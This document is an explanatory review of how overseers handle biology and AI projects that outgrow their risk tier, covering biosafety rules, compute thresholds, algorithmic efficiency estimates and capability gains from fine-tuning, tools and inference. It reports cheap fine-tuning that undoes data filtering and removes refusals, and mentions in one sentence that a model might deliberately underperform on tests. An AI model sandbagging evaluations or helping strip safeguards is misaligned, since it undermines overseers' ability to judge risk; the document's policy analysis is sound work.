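# Handling research projects that become higher-risk partway through supervised development

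## How research is admitted by risk level, and how a project can outgrow its level

Supervised development is research or model-building under the continuing oversight of a funder, a regulator, a review committee or a company's internal safety body. Before the work starts, the overseer usually decides how dangerous it could become and places it in a risk tier, a class of projects that must all have the same safeguards. This step is called admission. Routine genetic work on a harmless laboratory bacterium may need little more than a registration form, while anyone who handles the Ebola virus in the United States must pass a records check and work under physical security.

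Admission works well as long as the project stays roughly as it was when admitted, but some projects change. An experiment can yield a more dangerous organism than anyone expected, and an AI model can pick up a harmful skill from a later round of training. The overseer then has to reassess the risk, in a re-review, when the work has already cost money and may already have produced the hazard.

### Why overseers sort projects before they start

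Institutions match the level of review to the level of risk, mostly because review is expensive and most research is harmless. US institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, must have a biosafety committee that reviews work with engineered genetic material. UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an outline for the university's own scientists, describes the levels of review. Some experiments need approval from both NIH and the committee before they begin, some need only the committee's approval, and some only have to be registered on the day work starts.

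NIH wants to go further. Its slides on modernising these rules list as a goal a framework that lets institutions "allocate resources effectively" (NIH, 2026), and it published a draft in August 2026. At present, nobody may approve an experiment on the committee's behalf. The draft would let one or a few members do so for some classes of experiment, such as work with well-characterised cell lines, according to NIH's table of the proposed changes (NIH, 2026).

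The people who do the reviewing had asked for something similar. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety officers, proposed three tiers in March 2026:

- registration, or a check by one designated person, for work such as inserting harmless marker genes;
- a faster review by designated committee members for familiar work with moderately dangerous organisms;
- full committee review for the most dangerous pathogens and for novel procedures such as gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.

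Biosafety officers have an obvious interest in less paperwork, but the numbers seem to be on their side. Even in gain-of-function research, which alters what an organism can do, the experiments that raise biosafety concerns are "an extremely small subset", according to the American Society for Microbiology, which Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* quotes. (The society speaks for microbiologists, so it is not a neutral party either.)

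The other reason is that a scientist who knows the rule in advance can plan for it, by choosing a milder strain or budgeting for a better laboratory before hiring anyone. One respondent to ABSA International's survey complained that investigators now tend to learn their duties late, when the grant agreement is about to be signed.

Predictable rules tend to be crude. A list of dangerous organisms, for example, is easy to apply but misses anything not on it. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a recent US government shift from a limited list of pathogens to a judgement about the potential consequences of the research. NIH still uses risk groups, which rank organisms from 1 to 4 by the danger they pose to people, but in its *Request for Comment* (2026) it asks whether they remain a useful baseline when scientists are modifying the organism.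 The question is fair, because a risk group describes the starting organism and the worry is about what the research produces.

Sorting research by risk is newer in AI, and companies do much of it themselves. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, reports that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. These policies typically set thresholds, which are levels of a capability or measured quantity at which a higher tier applies. Some governments also set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training.

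### Some terms from AI and biology

Developers give a model most of its general knowledge in a first stage, pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer or act. Developers have recently improved performance considerably by letting models work longer on each problem, so a model's abilities can grow without another large training run.

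Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and the ones relevant here test mainly for dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer networks. In a 2025 call for proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described these tests as closer to "snapshots of current model performance" than to guides to future development. An evaluator can learn what a model does today and still have little idea what it will do after six months of fine-tuning and with better tools.

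Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. NIH's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication* (2014), a guide for research institutions, concedes that much of biology might qualify. US policy therefore concentrated on a narrower class, dual-use research "of concern", whose results people could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or national security. The official definition covers what one can reasonably anticipate "based on current understanding", so any classification can become outdated as understanding changes.

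### Where the checking falls in a project's life

Under the 2014 US rules for dual-use research, which later policies have replaced, the lead scientist checked whether a project used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and whether it could produce any of seven listed effects. If it used a listed pathogen or toxin, a committee at the institution, the institutional review entity (IRE), reviewed that assessment and decided whether the research was of concern. The institution reported the outcome to the funding agency within 30 days. For research of concern, the institution had 90 days from the IRE's decision to draft a plan for limiting the risk, and the agency had 60 more days to finalise it, so settling the conditions could take five months.

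Review slowed once the work began. The IRE had to review each active plan at least once a year. The lead scientist had to keep the criteria in mind throughout, including when writing progress reports and communicating findings. A project that the IRE had judged not to be of concern had no plan, so these rules did not require a yearly review. It returned to the IRE only if the scientist noticed a reason to send it.

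US rules for research on human volunteers similarly require less oversight of lower-risk studies. According to Iowa State University's *Changes to Continuing Review Requirements for non-exempt research* (2023), continuing review is meant to keep protections appropriate over the life of a study, but it may add little for many minimal-risk studies. Since January 2019, federal rules have not required it for most of them. Researchers must still get approval before changing a study and must report unanticipated problems. But they need not confirm each year that nothing has changed, according to draft guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, *When Continuing Review Is Not Required During the 6-Month Delay Period*. Unless the review board asks for more, a study with no changes or problems to report can run for years without scheduled contact between the researcher and the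 board.

The lack of scheduled review probably does no harm for nearly all low-tier studies. But the amount of checking depends on the tier, which is based on an initial judgment of the project's risk. A project that outgrows a low tier is therefore likely to do so when no review is scheduled. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) addresses part of this gap by allowing audits of up to 25% a year of researchers' statements that a proposal does not raise the policy's concerns, though those statements date from the proposal stage.

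Projects get attention again when a scientist wants to publish. In *Dual-use research of concern guidelines*, written for a network of laboratories that share virus samples, Sett (2024) observes that dual-use questions often come up only at this stage, even though research questions drift and can lead to unexpected results well before it. By the time a manuscript exists, the experiment is over and several people know the result.

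AI development follows even less of a fixed schedule. Developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the model meets its specification, then keep updating it after release, so its capabilities build up over successive rounds. It is hard to say when such a project is complete. Outsiders also see little of the process, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they see even less when a company uses a system only internally.

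### Three reasons a project may deserve a higher tier

In 2014 NIH advised committees to revise a risk plan after a change in the research plan, an unexpected finding or a technological development. Slightly broader versions of these three triggers cover AI research: a change in the project, in what is known about it, or in the world around it.

The 2014 rules did not cover officially recognised weakened strains of the listed pathogens, but they did apply if a laboratory altered such a strain in a way that restored its virulence. A developer makes a comparable change to a project by fine-tuning a modest model until it becomes good at attacking networks.

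What is known about a system can change even when the system does not. In 2025, for example, several AI developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon. An inconclusive test removes the grounds for treating a model as low-risk, even though testing does not make the model more capable. But these models had also improved at scientific tasks. Changes in a system and in what is known about it often occur together, and an overseer may struggle to separate them.

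Sometimes a project's status changes only because the rules do, while the work and people's understanding of it stay the same. The July 2026 US policy bars federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, and officials must review the list of countries at least annually, so a foreign collaboration can lose its eligibility without any change in its research. Rule changes can also lower a risk tier. UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024), a university's summary, reports that NIH moved West Nile virus and Saint Louis encephalitis virus to risk group 2 to match the containment advice in the standard US biosafety manual. NIH (2024) set September 30, 2024, as the effective date.

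Who is likely to notice that a project has outgrown its level depends on why it did. NIH argued in 2014 that investigators are often best placed to see the dual-use implications of their own work, and Sett likewise prefers to rely on those who do the practical research. This argument is convincing when the project itself has changed, and mostly convincing for a surprising result, provided the scientist recognises it and is willing to report it. The argument is much weaker for changes in the outside world, because a virologist has no special knowledge of a government's country list or of a new technology that makes an old result easier to misuse.

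For these cases the overseer needs a trigger, an event or measurement that obliges someone to test, report, halt or review. The trigger must be external to the project. Nobody has settled what it should be for AI. Open Philanthropy listed as an open question which advances in fine-tuning, tools and similar techniques should prompt a new evaluation of a model already in use.

### What the overseer can do, and the two ways to be wrong

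The choice is wider than stop or go. A halt is an ordered or self-imposed stop to all or part of a project until conditions are met, and it sits towards the severe end of the range:

- Continue on the existing terms, if the re-review finds that the risk has not really risen.
- Continue with added safeguards. NIH's 2014 suggestions included tighter security, a changed experimental design and more frequent review. A committee could also name in advance the results that would send the project back to it before any further work.
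- Halt part of the work. NIH expected institutions to drop some aspects of a project only in "very rare" cases.
- Halt all of it. Some AI companies have made "if-then commitments" of this kind, for example to pause the training of more powerful models until certain safety measures are in place.
- End the project. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, a US board that reviews human studies may suspend or terminate its approval when a study breaks the board's requirements or is associated with unexpected serious harm to its subjects. The board must state its reasons.

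Overseers also need a way to lower a project's containment level, and NIH's August 2026 draft would make this harder for more dangerous organisms. A local committee could lower the level for organisms in risk group 2, but the first request for groups 3 and 4 would go to NIH.

Whichever option the overseer picks can miss a real escalation or stop harmless work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which early action may be useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed.

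An overseer can use elementary decision theory to roughly weigh a missed escalation against a needless stop. Let p be the probability that the escalation is real, M the harm from missing it, and S the harm from stopping harmless work. Stopping is better on average when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × S, or equivalently when p is larger than S / (S + M). If a miss would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the overseer should stop the work whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1%.

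I would not rely on such a formula, because p and M are guesses in the cases that matter most. It also assumes that stopping prevents the harm, which is false if the result is already public. The formula does show the value of options between continuing and stopping everything. Halting one experiment is far less disruptive than halting a laboratory, so if the partial halt would contain the danger, weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

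The two errors also differ in how visible they are. A scientist whose harmless project has been stopped knows at once and will complain, but a missed escalation may stay hidden for years, so an overseer who learns mainly from complaints will probably become more lenient over time. A mistaken halt wastes time and perhaps loses staff, but the overseer can lift it. A missed escalation can be impossible to undo, because a developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights for anyone to download.

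## Efficiency gains and fixed compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want to classify AI projects before training starts cannot test the finished models, so they have mostly relied on training compute, which can be estimated in advance. EU regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The US federal government also used 10^26 in an executive order of October 2023, which it revoked in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

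These thresholds stay fixed while the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. A project well below the threshold when admitted can therefore produce a model as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind without crossing it.

### Why laws count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue in detail for the measure. A developer planning a run that costs millions of dollars already calculates the compute for its budget, so a regulator can have the figure before training begins. Cloud companies can check it from their usage records without seeing the model or its data. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will normally get a worse model, at least with the same algorithms, but it might lose little by tuning a model to do badly on one particular test. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations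 and $70 million for 10^26, so thresholds at these levels don't affect most universities and start-ups.

When a model crosses the EU compute threshold, its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply even if no one has found the model dangerous, though the developer can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds should be used in roughly this way, as an initial filter that helps regulators and developers identify models that need closer scrutiny. Capability evaluations would then determine which safeguards each model needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of first checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and doing a fuller ecological assessment only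 if it does.

Heim and Koessler treat compute as an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss (a model's error at its training task, such as predicting the next word), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They may be weakest in biology, where specialised tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models and depend much more on the quality of their data. The 2023 executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense.

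### How better algorithms lower the cost of a capability

Suppose that the compute needed for some capability halves every h months. If the capability costs C0 today, then after t months it costs

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

The usual value of h comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Rounding h to 8 months gives three halvings in two years, so a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP at the start would need an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, at the end.

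A project might be admitted to a low tier because each of its training runs will use 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU figure. It can match the original 10^25 FLOP model once the compute required has fallen fivefold, which takes h × log2(5) = 8 × 2.32, or about 18.6 months (10 to 33 months across the confidence interval). Its compute budget will not have grown, so it will still formally belong in the low tier.

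The project has to train a new model to benefit from better pre-training methods, because they do not improve a finished one. The formula therefore shows a risk in approvals that cover a series of models of about the same size. It also applies only if the project's staff learn of the new methods and use them, which is more likely for published techniques than for a rival's secrets.

### Faster estimates from 2025 and 2026

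The 2024 study covered only pre-training, and only up to 2023. Researchers have since tried to measure more recent progress, and most of their central estimates are higher.

Because benchmarks saturate within a year or two, Ho, Denain and colleagues (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025) used overlapping scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability equals k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with ln(F), and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since each generation shared a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each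 year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Using only Llama 2 gives 4× a year and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

A simpler method produced the highest figures. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line to the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that favours strict international limits on AI.) The compute needed falls 16× a year on the median line and 60× a year on an average weighted by the analyst's judgement. These lines often rest on only a handful of models, so they can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a 5^12 improvement, or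 more than 200 million times.

That example comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 literature review published by Epoch AI and written by Anson Ho, who also led the benchmark study. His best guess for efficiency gains, counting all training compute, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

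The table repeats the two sums from the worked example for each estimate.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Halving time (months) | Cost after 24 months of a capability that cost 10^25 FLOP | Months until 2 × 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, rounded | 2.8× | 8 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 18.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 4.6 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 10.8 |
| Epoch AI review | 10× | 3.6 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 8.4 |
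| MIRI, median | 16× | 3.0 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 7.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2.0 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.7 |

Ho's best guess implies that the low-tier project catches up in about eight months. His 80% interval runs from 5 to 28 months, so an overseer should not plan around the eight-month figure.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's includes post-training, which is training done after the initial run, and it measures how little compute a developer needs to match a level that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier because the follower can use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the compute. Analysts usually don't count the larger model's compute, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues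 excluded distilled models from their data for this reason. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that its figure was too high, but also that the older 3× estimate was too low.

Two estimates can also agree by coincidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates efficiency gains of about 3× a year, close to the 2024 figure, but it measures the falling price of running open models on benchmarks, adjusted for cheaper hardware. That price can fall even if training a model does not get cheaper.

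The statistics are also weak. The 2024 study assumed that all developers were equally skilled at any given date, which co-author Ho now calls clearly false. Researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which probably inflates the newer numbers somewhat. The main evidence for rapid progress is that several methods, all flawed, give a severalfold fall each year.

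### Small projects may gain less

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the formula's assumption that efficiency gains are the same for everybody. They took a small transformer, the modern type of language model, and swapped out its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements reduced compute by 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

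The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, the team attributed 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes produced larger gains at larger scale. For small models, the team could explain an improvement of less than 100× between 2012 and 2023, whereas the 2024 study's method implied 22,000×.

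*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while the developer has enough compute to exploit them. After that, capability stops rising until the compute budget grows. If this case holds in practice, a small project with a fixed compute budget is less likely to outgrow its tier than the table suggests.

Ho takes the result seriously but points out that the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions concern models trained with 10^23 FLOP. The team also did not test better data or post-training in its own experiments. Ho thinks better data explains much of recent progress, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. So a small project probably gains little from new architectures but may gain a lot from data generated by a larger model.

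### More developers, and more from each budget

Cheaper training lets more developers reach a given capability and lets each developer build a more capable model for the same money. An overseer needs to respond differently to these two effects.

Efficiency gains put dangerous capabilities within reach of more developers by lowering the cost of training. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25-operation run at $7 million, assuming a low rental price and leaving out staff and earlier experiments. After two years, matching that run's results would cost about $900,000 at the 2024 rate of efficiency gains, or $70,000 at Ho's, even if chips got no cheaper. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Cheaper chips only let more developers afford 10^25 operations, while better algorithms also increase what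 those operations can produce. *The Closing Window* (2026) extrapolates the trend to a point where dangerous models can be trained on small clusters that nobody monitors, and eventually perhaps on a single consumer graphics card. Conditions on admitted projects cannot prevent this, because they don't apply to developers who never sought admission.

An overseer's direct concern is how much a single project can gain without using more compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although the two took about the same compute to train. Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute held constant, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. For comparison, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are about 0.3 units apart, and the best models have been gaining about 0.55 a year from all causes. A developer who keeps every compute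 commitment could therefore progress about half as fast as the leading companies, so if a project is admitted on the basis of compute alone, its admission should have an expiry date.

### Whether a crude filter is still worth having

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticized compute thresholds in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that any threshold may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she misunderstands the purpose of the thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. They concede that the proxy is crude, but consider this acceptable because it is only used to decide who gets a closer look.

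That answer works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers can ask for an exemption after some tests and paperwork, but less well for dangerous models below it, which get no closer look. Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a threshold is off by a factor of ten after about two years, and at 10× a year, after one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, found that the correlation had already weakened, partly because developers now add so much capability after the initial training.

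But Hooker does not offer another number that a regulator can know before training starts, so compute is probably still the best available measure for deciding which projects to admit. This defence is much less persuasive when it is used to justify leaving a project alone for two years because its compute has not changed.

### Four ways to repair the threshold

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but the regulator would have to choose how fast. Ho's 80% interval implies dividing the threshold by anywhere from 4 to 2,500 over two years, so a threshold of 10^25 could fall to anywhere between 2.5 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^21. A much lower threshold would also cover start-ups and academic groups, at considerable cost to them and to the regulator. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should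 fall. A slower fall may also be justified if society has learned to defend itself against a capability, because models that have it may no longer need the same scrutiny.

There is also pressure to raise compute thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs grow about 5× a year, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and Ansari reports that they recommend raising it to 10^26. This approach makes sense if the aim is to find models that can do something new. But a project that slowly acquires an ability the leading models had two years earlier will never be in the top 20, so this approach will miss it, even though the ability may be just as dangerous as it was then.

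Effective compute is meant to build the correction into the measure by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP with methods five times more efficient than the reference counts as 10^25, so the low-tier project in the example would cross the threshold at the right time. However, the size of the gain depends on how it is measured. Loss is easy to measure but a weak indicator of danger, and benchmarks, which track danger more closely, are easier to game. The developer can only forecast effective compute before training, and an outsider may need access to trade secrets to check it afterwards. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use effective compute internally, for instance to decide when to run safety tests, and that regulators not use it for now.

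Capability tests avoid the conversion by measuring the dangerous ability directly. They come too late to inform admission decisions, they are expensive, and they cannot easily show that an ability is absent, because small changes in a prompt can alter the result. A developer can also choose convenient tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. Compute and tests complement each other fairly well, since regulators can use compute to decide which models to test first. EU law provides a partial remedy for models below the threshold, although someone has to notice the model first. The Commission may classify such a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

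The last fix is for a regulator to review the threshold regularly. Heim and Koessler wanted the US Commerce Department to check its thresholds at least every couple of months. A rule could also adjust the threshold automatically, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, but that would only raise it as the largest runs grow. Frequent revision is a burden on developers, who may plan a long project under one rule and finish it under another.

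### The EU number in 2026

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no schedule or formula for doing so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

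Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to cross it. The Act's official text of 27 July 2026 incorporates a round of amendments but keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. EU negotiators had settled the Act in December 2023, 31 months earlier. At the 2024 study's rate, a developer in July 2026 could match a December 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If Ho's rate of 10× a year had held throughout, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP would have been enough.

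## Capability added by fine-tuning, tools and scaling

A developer can make a finished model more capable without better algorithms by training it further, connecting it to tools or letting it work longer on each problem. The team, the stated aim and even the model's name may stay the same, so the work doesn't look like a new project and the original approval still seems to apply.

The extra training usually takes little compute. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute, and at about 14% in the largest typical case they knew of in 2024. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. With a fivefold gain, the low-tier project in the earlier example, which used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, would have a model that performs like one trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. If the extra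 training used 1% of the original compute, the project's official count would rise only to 2.02 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Change | What the model gains | Cost relative to the original training | Does a count of training compute register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on specialist data | Knowledge or skill in one field | Often below 1% | Yes, but the addition is tiny |
| Reinforcement learning | Better strategies, learned from its own attempts | Usually small in 2024, larger since | Yes, mostly |
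| Tools | Facts and actions it lacked | Close to zero | No, unless the developer also trains it to use them |
| More inference compute | Longer or repeated attempts | Nothing in advance; the user pays each time | No |
| A larger training run | Broad improvement | Often several times the original | Yes, in full |

### Fine-tuning can restore what a developer left out

Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data so the model never learns it. An overseer might place a project in a lower tier because of this precaution, and would then need to know whether it still works after later fine-tuning.

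In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), some on a full dataset and some on a version without texts about dual-use biology. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

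But 300 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning run of this size costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, and suggest that good data would be harder to get than computing time. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 making the fairly harmless texts and test questions that O'Brien's team used.

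Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein models, which learn from the sequences of natural proteins and can predict such things as how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically release these models openly, and they are small enough for many groups to modify. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Removing the viral proteins had more effect on larger models. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in viral proteins by 0.124 (1 is perfect agreement) and left predictions for other proteins about as good as before. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses.

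Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case cost $47 to $79 in computing time. Training the largest model originally took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP (using the common approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens), and the fine-tuning added 0.25% to 0.42% to that. The original training was far below the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the 2023 US executive order set for biological models.

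A laboratory could undo data filtering with no bad intent, for instance by fine-tuning a filtered model on viral proteins for vaccine research. Ordinary fine-tuning seems safer, since the missing biological knowledge did not return when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on general encyclopaedia text. A trigger based on the subject of the new data would therefore be much more useful than one based on compute.

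### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to estimate how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They were simulating a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They compared the results with those of other open models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

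Biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On one test of long written answers, the released version had scored zero because it refused, and the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts. But the fine-tuned version beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

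Fine-tuning barely changed cybersecurity scores. The gain on professional-level hacking problems was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had already received extensive training in acting independently, and that most of its failures were general ones, such as poor time management. Fine-tuning probably adds most when the original training left out some knowledge or taught the model to refuse, and less when the developer has already trained an ability extensively.

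According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The finding applies to a 2025 model, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review before publication. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. After METR asked for further checks on the protocol test, OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated the scores and reran all the models.

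METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the thresholds.

OpenAI's scenario also left out a case that matters for supervised development, in which a better-resourced organisation, such as a biology start-up, does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the weights. METR mentions this example in a footnote and adds that the increase in dangerous ability could be accidental.

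### Tools and longer attempts

A tool can supply knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their models the passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous topics, stopped models from using the passages this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The team adds that if a search tool can find the information, a person could also find it without the model, so the extra danger may be limited.

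The value of a tool depends on the task. In the gpt-oss study, web browsing contributed to the gains in biology. But in cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

More inference compute can make a large difference when success is easy to recognise. In a Princeton-led study, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one high-end chip, costing less than $36, and no help from a stronger model. The attacker's agent, a model that works through a task in repeated steps with tools, solved an average of 58% of 36 problems from a high-school hacking contest with a single attempt at each. Within the budget, the success rate rose to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. The most effective changes were letting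 the agent try again and having it revise its own instructions after each failure, neither of which involved training.

Part of that gain comes from comparing one attempt with several. Repetition helps an attacker who can start over, for example when decrypting a file on their own computer, but it helps much less against a live system that locks an account after a few failures. Returns also diminished as the number and length of attempts grew.

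Even at its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the chip could perform fewer than 3 × 10^19 operations in eight hours, about one 350,000th of the EU threshold. Most of those operations would not count towards the threshold anyway, because they are inference.

OpenAI's researchers got much less from extra inference. Gpt-oss's biology scores did not improve when they had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking problems. The two findings are compatible because retrying helps if one attempt in ten is right and the agent can identify it, but a majority vote cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

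*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found uneven effects when it used completed runs by security agents to calculate how the agents would have done with a limit of $0.80 per problem. Larger budgets improved results on offensive problems, by very different amounts for different models, but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive exercise. An overseer therefore cannot apply a standard multiplier for inference. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number and length of attempts until scores level off, and show that the scores have done so.

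### Larger runs, and whether abilities jump

A larger training run is the easiest change to see in a compute count, because a run that uses ten times the computation adds ten times as much to the total. It can still go unreviewed if the approval covers a research programme without limiting the size of each run.

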